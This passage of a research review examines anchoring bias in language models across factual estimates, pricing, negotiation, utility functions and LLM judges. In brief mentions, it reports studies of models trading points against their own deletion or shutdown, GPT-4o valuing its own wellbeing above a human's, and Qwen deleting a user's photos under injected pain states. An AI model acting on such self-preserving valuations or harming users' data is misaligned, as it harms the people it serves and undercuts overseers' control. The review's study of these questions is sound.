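| Llama-3.1-8B base | −3.5% | +4.2% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruction-tuned | −6.3% | +2.3% | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | −11.2% | +13.4% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruction-tuned | −14.1% | +20.2% | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The effect remains with a better control, as all the average shifts are towards the anchor. Three of the four models fit the earlier pattern of high anchors having a stronger effect, some by a small margin. The exception is the instruction-tuned Llama model, in which the low anchor moved the average estimate nearly three times as far as the high one, although the distances were almost equal.

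The size of the effect in these tests also depends partly on how many answers the model can choose from. The instruction-tuned Qwen model moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66 percent of questions when it had nine options, but on only 2 percent when it had two. The results may therefore not carry over to models that write their own figures.

### Tracing the anchor through the model

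Researchers have studied how the anchor affects the answer by examining either the parts of the prompt or the model's internal calculations. Valencia-Clavijo (2025) took the first approach in *Anchors in the Machine*, testing six small models, the largest of which was Llama-2-7B. The questions were variations on the one about African countries in the United Nations, such as what percentage of members are Asian. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 increased the models' estimates by a median of 7 percentage points, an anchoring index of about 0.13. In the original human experiment, the difference was 20 points, an index of about 0.36, but people answered only the question about African countries, which the models were not asked.

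Valencia-Clavijo then divided each prompt into four parts: the scene, the comparison, the final question and the anchor. He removed the parts in every possible combination to calculate the anchor's Banzhaf value, which is the average change in an answer's log probability when the anchor is added. In some models, this value did not match the anchor's effect on the estimates. GPT-Neo-125M often gave higher estimates after the high anchor even though the anchor's Banzhaf value had fallen.

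This mismatch can occur because the score averages the anchor's contribution over all 101 answers from 0 to 100 percent. If an anchor made high answers more likely and low answers less likely, its average contribution could be zero even though it strongly affected the estimate. Valencia-Clavijo doesn't claim that the method reveals how the models work internally.

Huang and colleagues studied the internal processing of Llama-3.1-8B with a method called activation patching. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers first ran the model normally and saved its activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to important tokens, such as the anchor and the subject of the question, which disrupted the answer. Finally, they repeated the disrupted run but restored one saved activation at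 a time. If restoring an activation brings the model's probabilities closer to those of the normal run, that activation helped produce the answer.

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the earlier layers, and the model's answer to the comparison hardly mattered. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect, which later processing might dilute. This goes further than the evidence, because later layers may use information about the anchor that the model has already copied to other tokens, in which case restoring the anchor's activations would have no effect. The test also covered only ten questions, chosen because the model had anchored on them. Because the noise disrupted the question as well as the anchor, the test shows which tokens influenced the answer, but not which activations made it anchored rather than unanchored.

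The multiple-choice study by Owusu and colleagues comes closer to this by comparing each anchored prompt with its matched control. They used circuit localisation, a method for finding a small set of components, or connections between components, that can account for a behaviour. They measured the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the answer equal to the anchor. A smaller difference means that the anchor's score has risen relative to the correct answer's.

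To test a set of connections, the researchers kept those connections at their control-run values and set everything else to its anchored-run values. Suppose the gap is 4 points in the control run and 2 points in the anchored run. If keeping 5 percent of the connections at their control-run values gives a gap of 3.8, those connections recover 1.8 of the 2 points lost, or 90 percent.

Sets of connections recovered the lost gap better than sets of whole components. The anchor's influence therefore seems to depend on how information passes between parts of the model rather than on a few individually biased parts. Within each model, the most important 5 percent of connections for low anchors overlapped by about two-thirds with those for high anchors. Connections selected with one anchor also worked well for the other over a range of set sizes, while random sets did much worse.

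Connections found in a base model were less reliable in its instruction-tuned version, and vice versa. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the top 5 percent of that model's own connections recovered 92 percent of the gap, but those selected from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29 percent. A method that blocks anchors in one version might therefore fail in the other.

The important connections tended to begin in the earlier layers in Llama and in the middle and later layers in Qwen. The early effect that Huang and colleagues found may therefore be a feature of Llama rather than of anchoring in general.

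These results describe a pathway, but they don't explain why an irrelevant number becomes a candidate answer. Because the anchor is itself a possible answer, some of the effect may come from models' tendency to repeat a number that has just appeared in the prompt. That tendency could raise the probability of 79 without otherwise raising the model's estimate of Gandhi's age. Shifts towards answers near the anchor, but not equal to it, would be better evidence that the estimate had changed.

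Researchers often use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for this work because they can download them and inspect every activation, which the developers of the leading commercial models don't allow. But SynAnchors found that small models anchor more than large ones, so the mechanism may also differ. The circuit study also measured the scores just before the model chose a letter. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before that point, and can mention, reject or return to the anchor in them. Two model families of similar size already differ in where the effect occurs, so we can't assume that a much larger reasoning model works like either of them.

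### From facts to unfamiliar harms

If certainty also makes valuations less susceptible to anchors, anchors should have the most effect when a model has no settled figure for an outcome. For example, a model might assign similar probabilities to $50, $500 and $5,000 as the price of a week without running water. An irrelevant number in the prompt should then move its answer more than it would move its estimate of a well-known fact. This would match the finding that people anchor more when they consider a wide range of answers plausible. It is only a prediction, because none of these studies measured certainty about a valuation and then tested whether an anchor changed it.

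A harm that is unfamiliar to people may be familiar to a model. Very few people have put a price on a human life, but governments publish official figures for reducing the risk of death, and a model that has learned these figures may give one of them a high probability. An everyday nuisance that many people have experienced, on the other hand, may have no common price in the model's training text. The prediction depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities are, so researchers would have to measure that for each harm rather than infer it from how unusual the harm is.

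A model's certainty about the price of a harm would be harder to measure than its certainty in the slot-machine test. Nine answers are enough to cover the plausible ages at which Gandhi died, but prices for a harm could range from a few dollars to millions, so the model's apparent certainty would depend on which prices the researchers listed. They could instead ask for a price many times without an anchor and see how much the answers vary. This would also work for commercial models whose probabilities researchers can't see.

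Even if the prediction is right, a valuation that resists anchors could still be bad. On factual questions, models' wrong answers were about as stable as their right ones. The researchers could tell them apart only because they knew the correct answers, and they would have no such check for the value put on a harm.

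## Do anchors move language models' valuations?

Researchers have run far fewer anchoring experiments on models' valuations than on their factual estimates. Most of the valuation experiments use consumer goods, and the answers have no consequences for the model, which has no money to spend and no use for the goods.

### Sixteen models and a social security number

In *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wadi and Fredette (2025) closely copied the MIT experiment on wine and keyboards, replacing the students with sixteen models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They chose six Amazon bestsellers with list prices from $42.49 to $64.99: coffee pods, a docking station, paper towels, a paperback book, a weighted vest and women's shorts.

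In the prompt, Wadi and Fredette told the model that its social security number ended in either 15 or 95, asked whether it would buy the product for that many dollars, and then asked for the most it would pay. Control prompts contained the same two questions without a number. They aimed for 100 answers from each model for every product and condition.

The average answer was $46.33 without an anchor, $30.64 after the low anchor and $77.95 after the high one. This gives an anchoring index of 0.59 and a logarithmic index of 0.51. The MIT students' index was between about 0.14 and 0.49, so the models' prices moved further than the students' did.

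Wadi and Fredette instead compare models with people using correlations between the anchor and the price. The correlation averaged 0.70 for the models and 0.39 for the students. The table shows half of the models.

| Model | Average correlation | Lowest and highest product |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.995 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.994 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 0.64 to 0.98 |
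| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | −0.04 to 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.05 to 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.48 | −0.31 to 0.95 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −0.05 | −0.17 to 0.04 |

These correlations are a poor measure of how strongly the models anchored. A model that always answered $50 after the low anchor and $51 after the high one would have a correlation of 1. Students have different tastes, which spreads out their bids and lowers the correlation, while repeated runs of one model vary much less. The students' digits also ranged from 0 to 99, whereas the models saw only two values, set far apart.

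The dollar averages are better evidence, but a few very high answers may have distorted them. Prices for the docking station averaged about $80, with a standard deviation of $207. GPT-4o mini's correlation was at least 0.98 for the book and the shorts but slightly negative for the docking station, and a few extreme answers could produce this difference. Perhaps some models occasionally gave the last four digits as the price, since these were 4315 or 4395. Medians would have shown how much extreme answers affected the results.

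Wadi and Fredette also conclude that newer models are worse at pricing. Llama 3 70B missed the list price by $33.16 on average, and the older Llama 2 70B by $17.57. However, about two-thirds of the answers in these averages came after an anchor, which pulled Llama 3's answers toward it but did not affect Llama 2's. Without an anchor, newer and larger models were generally more accurate. The newer models may therefore have better information about prices but also respond more to whatever the prompt contains.

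The design also doesn't rule out that the models recognise the experiment. The 2003 study is famous, and a model trained on descriptions of it could reproduce its result when a prompt mentions a social security number and a purchase.

It is also unclear what a model's willingness to pay measures. Without an anchor, the models' prices were on average about $7 below the list price, so the models may have been guessing what a shopper would pay. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning model Qwen3-4B set a lower price for selling an object than for buying it. People usually do the opposite. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to quote prices that seem fair to the other side. If so, those prices reflect a norm of fair dealing rather than any value the object has for the model.

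### When every answer is the same

Not every pricing experiment has found an anchoring effect. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) describes one in which five models set the launch price of a new smartwatch after seeing a low or a high number, with 20 runs per model in each condition.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Index of 13.12 percent |
| GPT-4.5 | Index of 5.67 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar | No shift, standard deviation of 0 |

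*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* concludes that anchoring depends on the model. That may be right, but the zero results don't prove that the anchors had no influence. Developers and researchers can adjust how randomly a model picks each token, and at the lowest setting it always picks the most probable one. Suppose a model gives $299 a probability of 60 percent and divides the rest among other prices. An anchor could cut the 60 percent to 45, and at the lowest setting the model would still answer $299 every time.

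Twenty identical answers then contain about as much information as one. They show that these two anchors did not change the model's most likely price for this watch, but a larger anchor or a different product might. Launch prices also tend to fall on a few conventional figures, so a small anchoring effect may not move the answer from $299 to $349. And if the answers within each group are identical, a t-test cannot assess the difference between the groups, because it relies on variation within them.

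A model's answers can have a standard deviation of zero and still be completely anchored. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) tested models that rate images. With one type of prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B repeated the anchor exactly when it was 2, 4, 6 or 8, so its answers didn't vary within each condition. Detecting anchoring therefore requires comparing answers between conditions, not measuring how much they vary within one.

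A model that gives stable answers without an anchor can still be swayed by one. In the experiment by Wadi and Fredette, Llama 4 Maverick's unanchored prices for the coffee pods, the vest and the shorts had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) that rounded to zero. Yet its anchored prices for all three had a correlation of 1.00 with the anchor. In the slot-machine experiment on factual questions, by contrast, greater certainty was associated with smaller shifts.

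### A suggested price for a T-shirt

In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini set the launch price of a premium T-shirt. The prompt gave the cost per shirt ($12), the target profit margin and competitors' prices for similar shirts ($40 to $95). Without a suggested price, Claude's average was $63.71 and GPT's was $56.97.

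In other runs, the prompt also included a price suggested by an intern, a colleague, a manager, a consulting firm, McKinsey, another language model or an unnamed earlier analysis. The table gives the anchoring index, calculated from the average shifts, for three pairs of suggestions.

| Suggested prices | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 percent below and above the model's usual price | 0.45 | 0.69 |
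| About 55 percent below and above | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| $10 and $160 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

These anchors are informative. A colleague who suggests $78 may know something about the market, but one who suggests $160 probably doesn't, so a sensible adviser would give the higher suggestion less weight. Both models did, though not perfectly. After a suggestion of $1,000, Claude's average price rose by only 48 cents, while GPT's rose by $5.55.

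Claude's price also depended on the source of the suggestion. It rose by $8.46 when McKinsey suggested $78 and by $5.17 when an intern did. GPT raised its price by about $11 after a suggestion of $70, whatever the source.

GPT's average price also rose by $3.55 when the suggestion was $58, its own median price. An anchor that close to the model's usual answer can't explain such a rise, so the sentence containing the suggestion must have affected the model in some other way. It is therefore safer to compare a high suggestion with a low one, as the index does, than to compare either with a prompt that has no suggestion.

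Making the cost and margin figures vaguer, or leaving some of them out, hardly changed the results. This may not count against the idea that anchors have more influence when a rater is uncertain, because the brief with missing figures still listed competitors' prices, which may have been the most useful guide.

The effects were largest when the model heard the suggestion after naming its own price. Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked the model whether it was sure and then mentioned the suggested price. When that price was about 20 percent above or below Claude's usual one, Claude switched to exactly that price at least 97 percent of the time. GPT did so in 26 percent of conversations for the lower price and 32 percent for the higher one. After up to five such challenges, Claude had accepted the $160 price in 83 percent of conversations, but the $10 price, which was below cost, in only 13 percent.

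This looks more like giving in than anchoring. With the more extreme suggestions, Claude's answers tended to be either the suggested price or close to its original one, and rarely in between. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48 as a competitive launch price for a shirt. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 and explained that the shirt belonged in the luxury range. Averaging such answers would make it look as if every price had moved moderately.

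Cohen and Hage-Youssef dropped a third model, Gemini 3 Flash, because its answers were unreliable. It also showed little or no sensitivity to the suggestions, so results from the remaining two may make the effect look more common among models than it is.

### Bargaining over an apartment

In a negotiation, the anchor comes from someone with an interest in the outcome. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models bargain over 161 listings from a dataset of online negotiations, with a target price for each side. In some runs, the researchers told the seller to open above its target, and in others they also warned the buyer about this tactic.

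The buyer scored 1 if it paid its target price, 0 if it paid an assumed maximum, and below 0 if it paid more than that. The maximum was 70 percent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's, so a loss of 0.38 points means the price rose by about 27 percent of the gap between the two targets.

| Buyer | Normal opening | High opening | High opening, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
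| o1 (reasoning) | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The seller was GPT-4o in the first two rows and Qwen2.5 in the other two. Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. The comparison between QwQ and Qwen2.5 supports this, and it is fairly close because QwQ's developers built it from Qwen2.5. Without a warning, a high opening offer lowered QwQ's score by 0.26 points and Qwen2.5's by 0.41. With a warning, it lowered Qwen2.5's score by 0.20 and left QwQ's unchanged.

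The evidence from o1 is weaker. The model got better prices than GPT-4o in every condition, but without a warning it lost 0.40 points when the opening price was high, slightly more than the 0.38 GPT-4o lost. It lost less than GPT-4o only when warned (0.20 points against 0.32). Reasoning may have helped o1 act on the warning rather than resist the number itself.

Unlike an arbitrary anchor, a seller's opening offer is evidence of what the seller hopes to get. The buyer also needs the seller's agreement, so even a buyer who knows exactly what an apartment is worth to her may have to pay more when the seller starts higher.

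The instruction also seems to have changed how the seller bargained afterwards. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. When told to open high, it asked for $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The opening offer rose by $200 but the final price rose by $300, because the seller conceded less. We therefore can't attribute the whole difference in price to the buyer's reaction to the higher opening offer.

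We also can't infer from the agreed price how much the buyer valued the apartment. The study's closest measure of valuation is a questionnaire that the models answered afterwards. Takenami and colleagues found that in 32 of 50 negotiations between GPT-4o models, the buyer reported more satisfaction after a high opening offer, even though it had paid more. They think the buyer saw the seller's concessions as a success. The opening offer may therefore have influenced how good the outcome seemed as well as the price, but it was part of the negotiation rather than an irrelevant number.

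### Tasks and harms

No published experiment appears to have given a language model a random number and then asked it to value a task, a novel outcome, or a hypothetical harm to itself or someone else. This case matters most to anyone who wants to use models' stated valuations of unfamiliar outcomes, but the evidence on it is indirect.

In the price studies, a nearly arbitrary number could strongly shift many models' stated willingness to pay for a product, even one with a well-known market price. Valuations of harms without such a price might be easier to shift, although the weak effects in replications with unpleasant sounds and drinks cast doubt on this. The sixteen models in the social security experiment all date from 2025 or earlier.

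In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated how they would feel about the outcomes of gambles, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When they rated each outcome alone, doubling a gain less than doubled the rating. When they could see their earlier ratings, or rated all the outcomes together, the ratings were more nearly proportional to the amounts. Numbers in the prompt therefore changed the models' valuations of hypothetical outcomes. But a model's earlier ratings are useful information about how it has been using the scale, and the comparison doesn't show how a random number would affect its ratings.

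*Scalable Delphi* (2026) also had models put a dollar figure on a real harm, the average ransom across all successful cyberattacks of a certain kind. The briefing said that 30 percent of victims paid and that those who did paid $550,000 on average, which makes $165,000 across all attacks. A panel of human experts answered with the $550,000 figure, while four of five simulated experts run on Claude Opus 4.1 started from about $165,000. Here the numbers were evidence, so the right response was to choose the relevant one, not to ignore both. The models were also estimating a fact, what attacks cost, rather than judging how bad they are.

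Forced choices between tasks or outcomes don't ask a model for a figure, so there is no stated number for an anchor to move. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used forced choices between outcomes in *Incoherent Values?*. Anthropic included a welfare assessment in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In *Exploring model welfare*, the company calls itself "deeply uncertain" about the subject and plans to study models' preferences and signs of distress. According to *Task Preferences*, a third-party summary, it measured the preferences of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, by having it choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 tasks.

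*Model Welfare*, from the same summary, lists "increased resilience to nudging" among the reasons for slightly more confidence in Mythos Preview's reports. A nudge could be any kind of hint or pressure, so we can't infer from this how the model would respond to an irrelevant number. *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on Anthropic's assessment of a later model, describes how access to internal documents lowered that model's estimate about its own moral status to between 15 and 35 percent, and suggests that the model was anchoring on the earlier Mythos system card. The documents contained arguments and evidence as well as numbers, so if this was anchoring, the anchor was informative.

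Other researchers have made models trade rewards against unwelcome outcomes. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), models could earn coins by visiting rooms with content they disliked, or spend them to reach content they preferred. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) offered eight models points in return for accepting AI-specific harms of varying intensity. The intensity at which a model stops taking the points implies a valuation of the harm, much as yes-or-no answers do in a survey about seabirds. The researchers set the number of coins or points, so changing the range on offer could in principle shift these valuations too.

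A direct test would not be hard to design. It could borrow the comparison between a random generator and a reliable source in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, which subtracts one logarithmic index from the other:

source selectivity = index with reliable source − index with random generator.

Suppose a model prices a week without running water, and its anchoring index is 0.5 when the numbers come from a reliable source and 0.1 when they come from the random number generator. Its selectivity is the difference, 0.4, so it mostly distinguishes evidence from noise, but the index of 0.1 shows that arbitrary anchors still affect its prices. In the original design, the anchors are 1.5 times too high or too low. A harm has no true price to multiply, so researchers would have to base the anchors on the prices the model gives when it sees no anchor.

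### What has a model experienced?

A language model has lived through none of the harms that people suffer, so the distinction between experienced and unexperienced outcomes can't help us predict for which harms its valuations will be more reliable.

Whether the model has read any prices for a harm may matter more. Its training text probably includes many first-hand accounts of floods and power cuts, and these could teach it a lot about which is worse. But few such accounts include how much money would have made up for the experience. The students who priced an unpleasant noise had just heard it, yet an arbitrary number still changed their price without detectably changing how they ranked the noise among other annoyances. Similarly, a model that has read about a harm could rank it fairly consistently but still change its price in response to an arbitrary number.

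Tasks are different, because a model may have practised thousands of similar ones in training. It may not remember them, but the training could still affect which tasks it chooses. For harms specific to AI systems, such as deletion, it has no first-hand accounts from anyone who has suffered them, and much of what it has read about them is speculation or fiction.

Asking the model what it has experienced wouldn't settle the matter, because its reports can miss internal changes that affect what it chooses. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes models that did not report pain states researchers had injected into their internal activations, even though the injections changed their choices. In one test, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photographs instead of a harmless alternative in 83 percent of trials with injected pain, compared with 16 percent with injected sadness. When the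 alternative was a switch that did nothing, the rates were much closer, at 73 and 62 percent. These results don't show that the model felt anything.

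## Do consistent valuations show that the values are not arbitrary?

A language model's valuations could show the same coherent arbitrariness as the prices people set for listening to an unpleasant noise, meaning that they could be consistent with one another and still depend on an arbitrary anchor. Consistency alone therefore can't rule out anchoring.

Suppose raters price 10, 20 and 40 minutes stuck in a lift at a fixed rate per minute, and an anchor sets that rate at $3 for one group and $9 for another.

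| Question | Answer if k = 3 | Answer if k = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| What payment would you want for 10, 20 and 40 minutes? | $30, $60, $120 | $90, $180, $360 |
| Which is worse, 20 minutes or 40? | 40 | 40 |
| How many times worse is 40 minutes than 10? | 4 | 4 |
| Would you do 20 minutes for $100? | Yes | No |
| How long would you stay for $180? | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |

Rankings and ratios are the same in both groups, so we can't learn k from any number of questions about them. We can learn it from any question that trades minutes for money, and the two groups' answers to those questions differ threefold. But a rater whose k is 9 will answer all the money questions consistently, so asking her more of them won't show that the 9 came from an anchor. To find that out, we have to compare her with someone who randomly received a different anchor.

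Comparing the lift with something the anchor hasn't affected can also help. Suppose both groups would want $100 for an evening of overtime. Their prices imply that the first group would rather spend 20 minutes in the lift than work the overtime, and that the second would rather work. If both groups choose the lift, the anchor has probably changed the price they give but not how bad they think the lift is.

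### Utilities and exchange rates

Economists describe consistent preferences with a utility function, which gives preferred outcomes higher numbers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) estimated utility functions for 23 language models from their choices between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, receiving $500,000 and a 10 percent fall in global poverty.

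They treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this description better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. But adding 5 to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The utilities therefore have no natural zero or unit, and we can't infer from a good fit what an outcome is worth in dollars unless the choices include dollar amounts.

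To compare quantities of different things, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good X:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

They then calculated how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Such exchange rates can be sensitive to small changes in utility. In an invented example, the curves for two countries both have a slope (a) of 0.5. A gap of 1.15 between the curves produces a tenfold exchange rate, because 0.5 × ln(10) is 1.15. If either curve moves by 0.35, the rate doubles or halves. The estimated utilities range from about −3 to 3, so a shift of 0.35 could easily go unnoticed in a ranking of 500 outcomes.

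### Points against pain

An earlier study, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), looked for the point at which a model gives up a reward to avoid something bad. Nine models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The researchers told them to maximise points, but also that choosing 3 would bring a momentary pain with an intensity from 1 to 10. Each model answered 50 times at each intensity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and mostly avoided 3 once the intensity passed a threshold.

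Choosing 3 earns one point more than choosing 2, so the threshold is the amount of pain that a model treats as worth one point. It plays the same role as k. The payoffs were always 1, 2 and 3, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would accept more pain for more points. Keeling and colleagues expect the thresholds to shift when the prompt changes, and argue that this wouldn't mean the models lack a detailed representation of pain. That seems right, because a model could reliably treat intense pain as worse than mild pain without having a fixed exchange rate between pain and points.

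*Beyond Mimicry* used the same game but replaced pain with outcomes such as shutdown, deletion and human oversight. Only 5 of 48 combinations of model and outcome met its criteria for a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed no trade-off at all. In one of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the extra point until the risk of deletion reached about 50 percent. This could reflect how the model weighs the risk, or it could reflect the scale in the prompt, which has 50 percent as its midpoint. If the scale ended at 40 percent and the model stopped taking the point at 20, it would be following the scale.

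### The price of a harbour view

Money makes the role of k easier to see. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had three models make 240 choices between hotel rooms on behalf of a user. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, access to a club lounge and three other features. From the choices, the researchers estimated how strongly each feature and the price affected a model's decision. Ignoring the sign,

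willingness to pay for a feature = effect of the feature / effect of one extra dollar.

The model's implied willingness to pay for each feature is the feature's effect divided by the effect of price. If something in the prompt halves the effect of price, the implied willingness to pay for every feature doubles, while the order of the features and the ratios between them stay the same.

The prompt can have a very large effect of this kind. When it said that the user was on a business trip and the company was paying, Gemini 3.1 Pro's implied values rose by a factor of 26 to 131, depending on the feature. When the prompt instead described three earlier choices in which the user had taken the more expensive room, the value of club access rose about sixfold for Llama 3.3 70B and tenfold for Gemini. These changes are not arbitrary, because a generous employer or a history of expensive choices is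 evidence of what the user wants. The ratios between features also changed, so the prompts did more than change k.

The order of the two rooms, however, carries no information. The table shows the values in Hong Kong dollars before and after Reusens and colleagues swapped the rooms, along with estimates from an earlier study of human guests.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
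|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511, then 193 | 116, then 365 | 264, then 241 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874, then 1,529 | 1,349, then 1,473 | 849, then 725 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616, then 1,234 | 712, then 747 | 439, then 403 | 122 |

GPT-4o's value for the view tripled and Llama's fell by more than half, while Gemini's three values changed by less than 15 percent. Some of this change is estimation error, since the view had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4o's choices in the original order. All three models valued club access most among these features in both orders, so the rankings were more stable than the values, at least for GPT-4o and Llama.

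### When two kinds of question disagree

So far, each study has used one kind of question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models' valuations agree across two kinds. They hypothesized that a single set of dollar values, one for each item, could reproduce a model's average answers to both.

The model first read a short description of what a user wanted, such as a cheap flight. In one kind of question, it had to estimate the most the user would pay for an item without seeing the item's price. In the other, it saw two items with their prices and had to estimate how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

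Suppose flight A costs $220 and flight B costs $360. The model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for A and $450 for B, so A is a bargain by $80 and B by $90. A direct comparison by the model should therefore show that B could cost $10 more and still be as good a deal as A. If the comparison instead shows that B would have to be $40 cheaper to match A, the two answers differ by $50 and lead to different recommendations.

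Ford and colleagues also compared offers A and B indirectly, through a third offer. The change from A to B should equal the change from A to the third offer plus the change from the third offer to B. They asked six models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. The table shows how often each check found a statistically significant disagreement, and how often the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

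| Model | Price and comparison disagree | They favour opposite offers | Direct and indirect routes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 13% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 8% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 2% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65% | 4% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 10% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 42% | 2% | 6% |

The hypothesis failed for all six models. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2 to 6 percent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 percent for hotels. Qwen appears to be the most consistent model in the table, but it had the largest error on hotels. Its low rates may be due to more variable answers, which make disagreements harder to detect.

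These results are evidence against treating a model's dollar figures as measurements of one underlying value. They don't show that anchors caused the disagreements. The listed prices in the comparison question may have given the model a starting point that it lacked when pricing an item alone, but the experiment didn't test this.

A model could also pass the test with arbitrary values. If an anchor added $100 to the price of every item, the user would pay up to $400 for A and $550 for B, and B could still cost exactly $10 more. The comparison question depends only on the difference between the values, so it can't detect a change that raises both equally. Multiplying every value by three would change the difference, but the model would still pass if its answers to the comparison questions changed to match. Ford and colleagues similarly point out that a perfectly consistent model might still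 assign values the user would reject.

### What stability does show

Consistency is still evidence that a model's answers aren't random. Mazeika and colleagues estimated utilities from some of the models' choices, and these utilities predicted other choices. The largest models also picked their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time in answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire.

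The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also correlated strongly across seven languages, different wordings of the question, typing errors and different labels for the options. They changed little when the question came after long extracts from software projects. Utilities measured at different levels of randomness in the models' answers had correlations above 0.99.

This evidence is in one respect stronger than the consistency of people in the noise experiments. A person remembers her first price and can keep later ones in line with it. A model that answers each question in a new conversation has no earlier answer to follow, so agreement across thousands of conversations must come from its training or from something all the prompts share. A stable preference for some lives over others would matter even if it were arbitrary in the sense that it came from an accident of training, which is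 different from being set by a number in the prompt.

However, none of these checks varied an irrelevant number, and the correlation between two sets of utilities is a poor way to detect a change in k. Suppose 10 of the 500 outcomes are sums of money, and an anchor raises the utility of each by one standard deviation. The correlation between the old and new utilities would still be about 0.99. But if the standard deviation is 1 and the money curve has a slope of 0.5, the dollar price of every other outcome would fall to about a seventh of what it was.

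### Adding an anchor

To test for anchoring, researchers would run the whole set of choices with a low random number at the start of every conversation, and again with a high one. They would then estimate utilities separately for each run and compare both the exchange rates and the rankings. They would also need to repeat each run with the same number to see how much the rates vary by chance.

For example, suppose the anchors are 10 and 1,000, and a model's choices imply that it values avoiding a day without running water at $200 after the low anchor and $600 after the high one. The logarithmic anchoring index would be 0.24. Both sets of choices could still be free of cycles, and both could rank the day without water in the same place among other harms.

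If the dollar rates moved but the rates between harms did not, the model's choices would show the same pattern as the rater in the lift, and researchers could still use them to compare one harm with another. If the rates between harms moved too, those comparisons would also depend on the prompt. If neither moved more than chance would explain, defenders of choice-based utilities would have evidence they can't get from their current checks, at least for numbers of that size in that position.

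## Does an earlier score or suggestion bias a rater?

Raters at work may see someone else's judgment of an item just before they rate it, such as an earlier score, a suggested label or a note of how many faults to expect. These anchors are more common than random numbers, which raters rarely see at work, and they are often informative. In most studies of such anchors, raters judge a text's quality, its category or the number of errors in it. Raters do not put a value on a harm in any of these studies, although in a few they judge whether a text is hateful or prohibited.

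### A low score for the previous draft

Companies use LLM judges to decide whether a text is good enough to publish or send. If the judge rejects a draft, a model can revise and resubmit it, and the earlier score may still be in the judge's prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that score affects the next one.

They had GPT-5.2 write 20 answers to tasks in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. They asked for competent but unexceptional work, and replaced answers that were uniformly excellent or poor. Eight models then scored each answer from 0 to 5 against written criteria, with 4 as the pass mark.

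The answers stayed the same across three versions of the prompt. The plain version had no information about earlier attempts. The second described the answer as a revision. The third also gave the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

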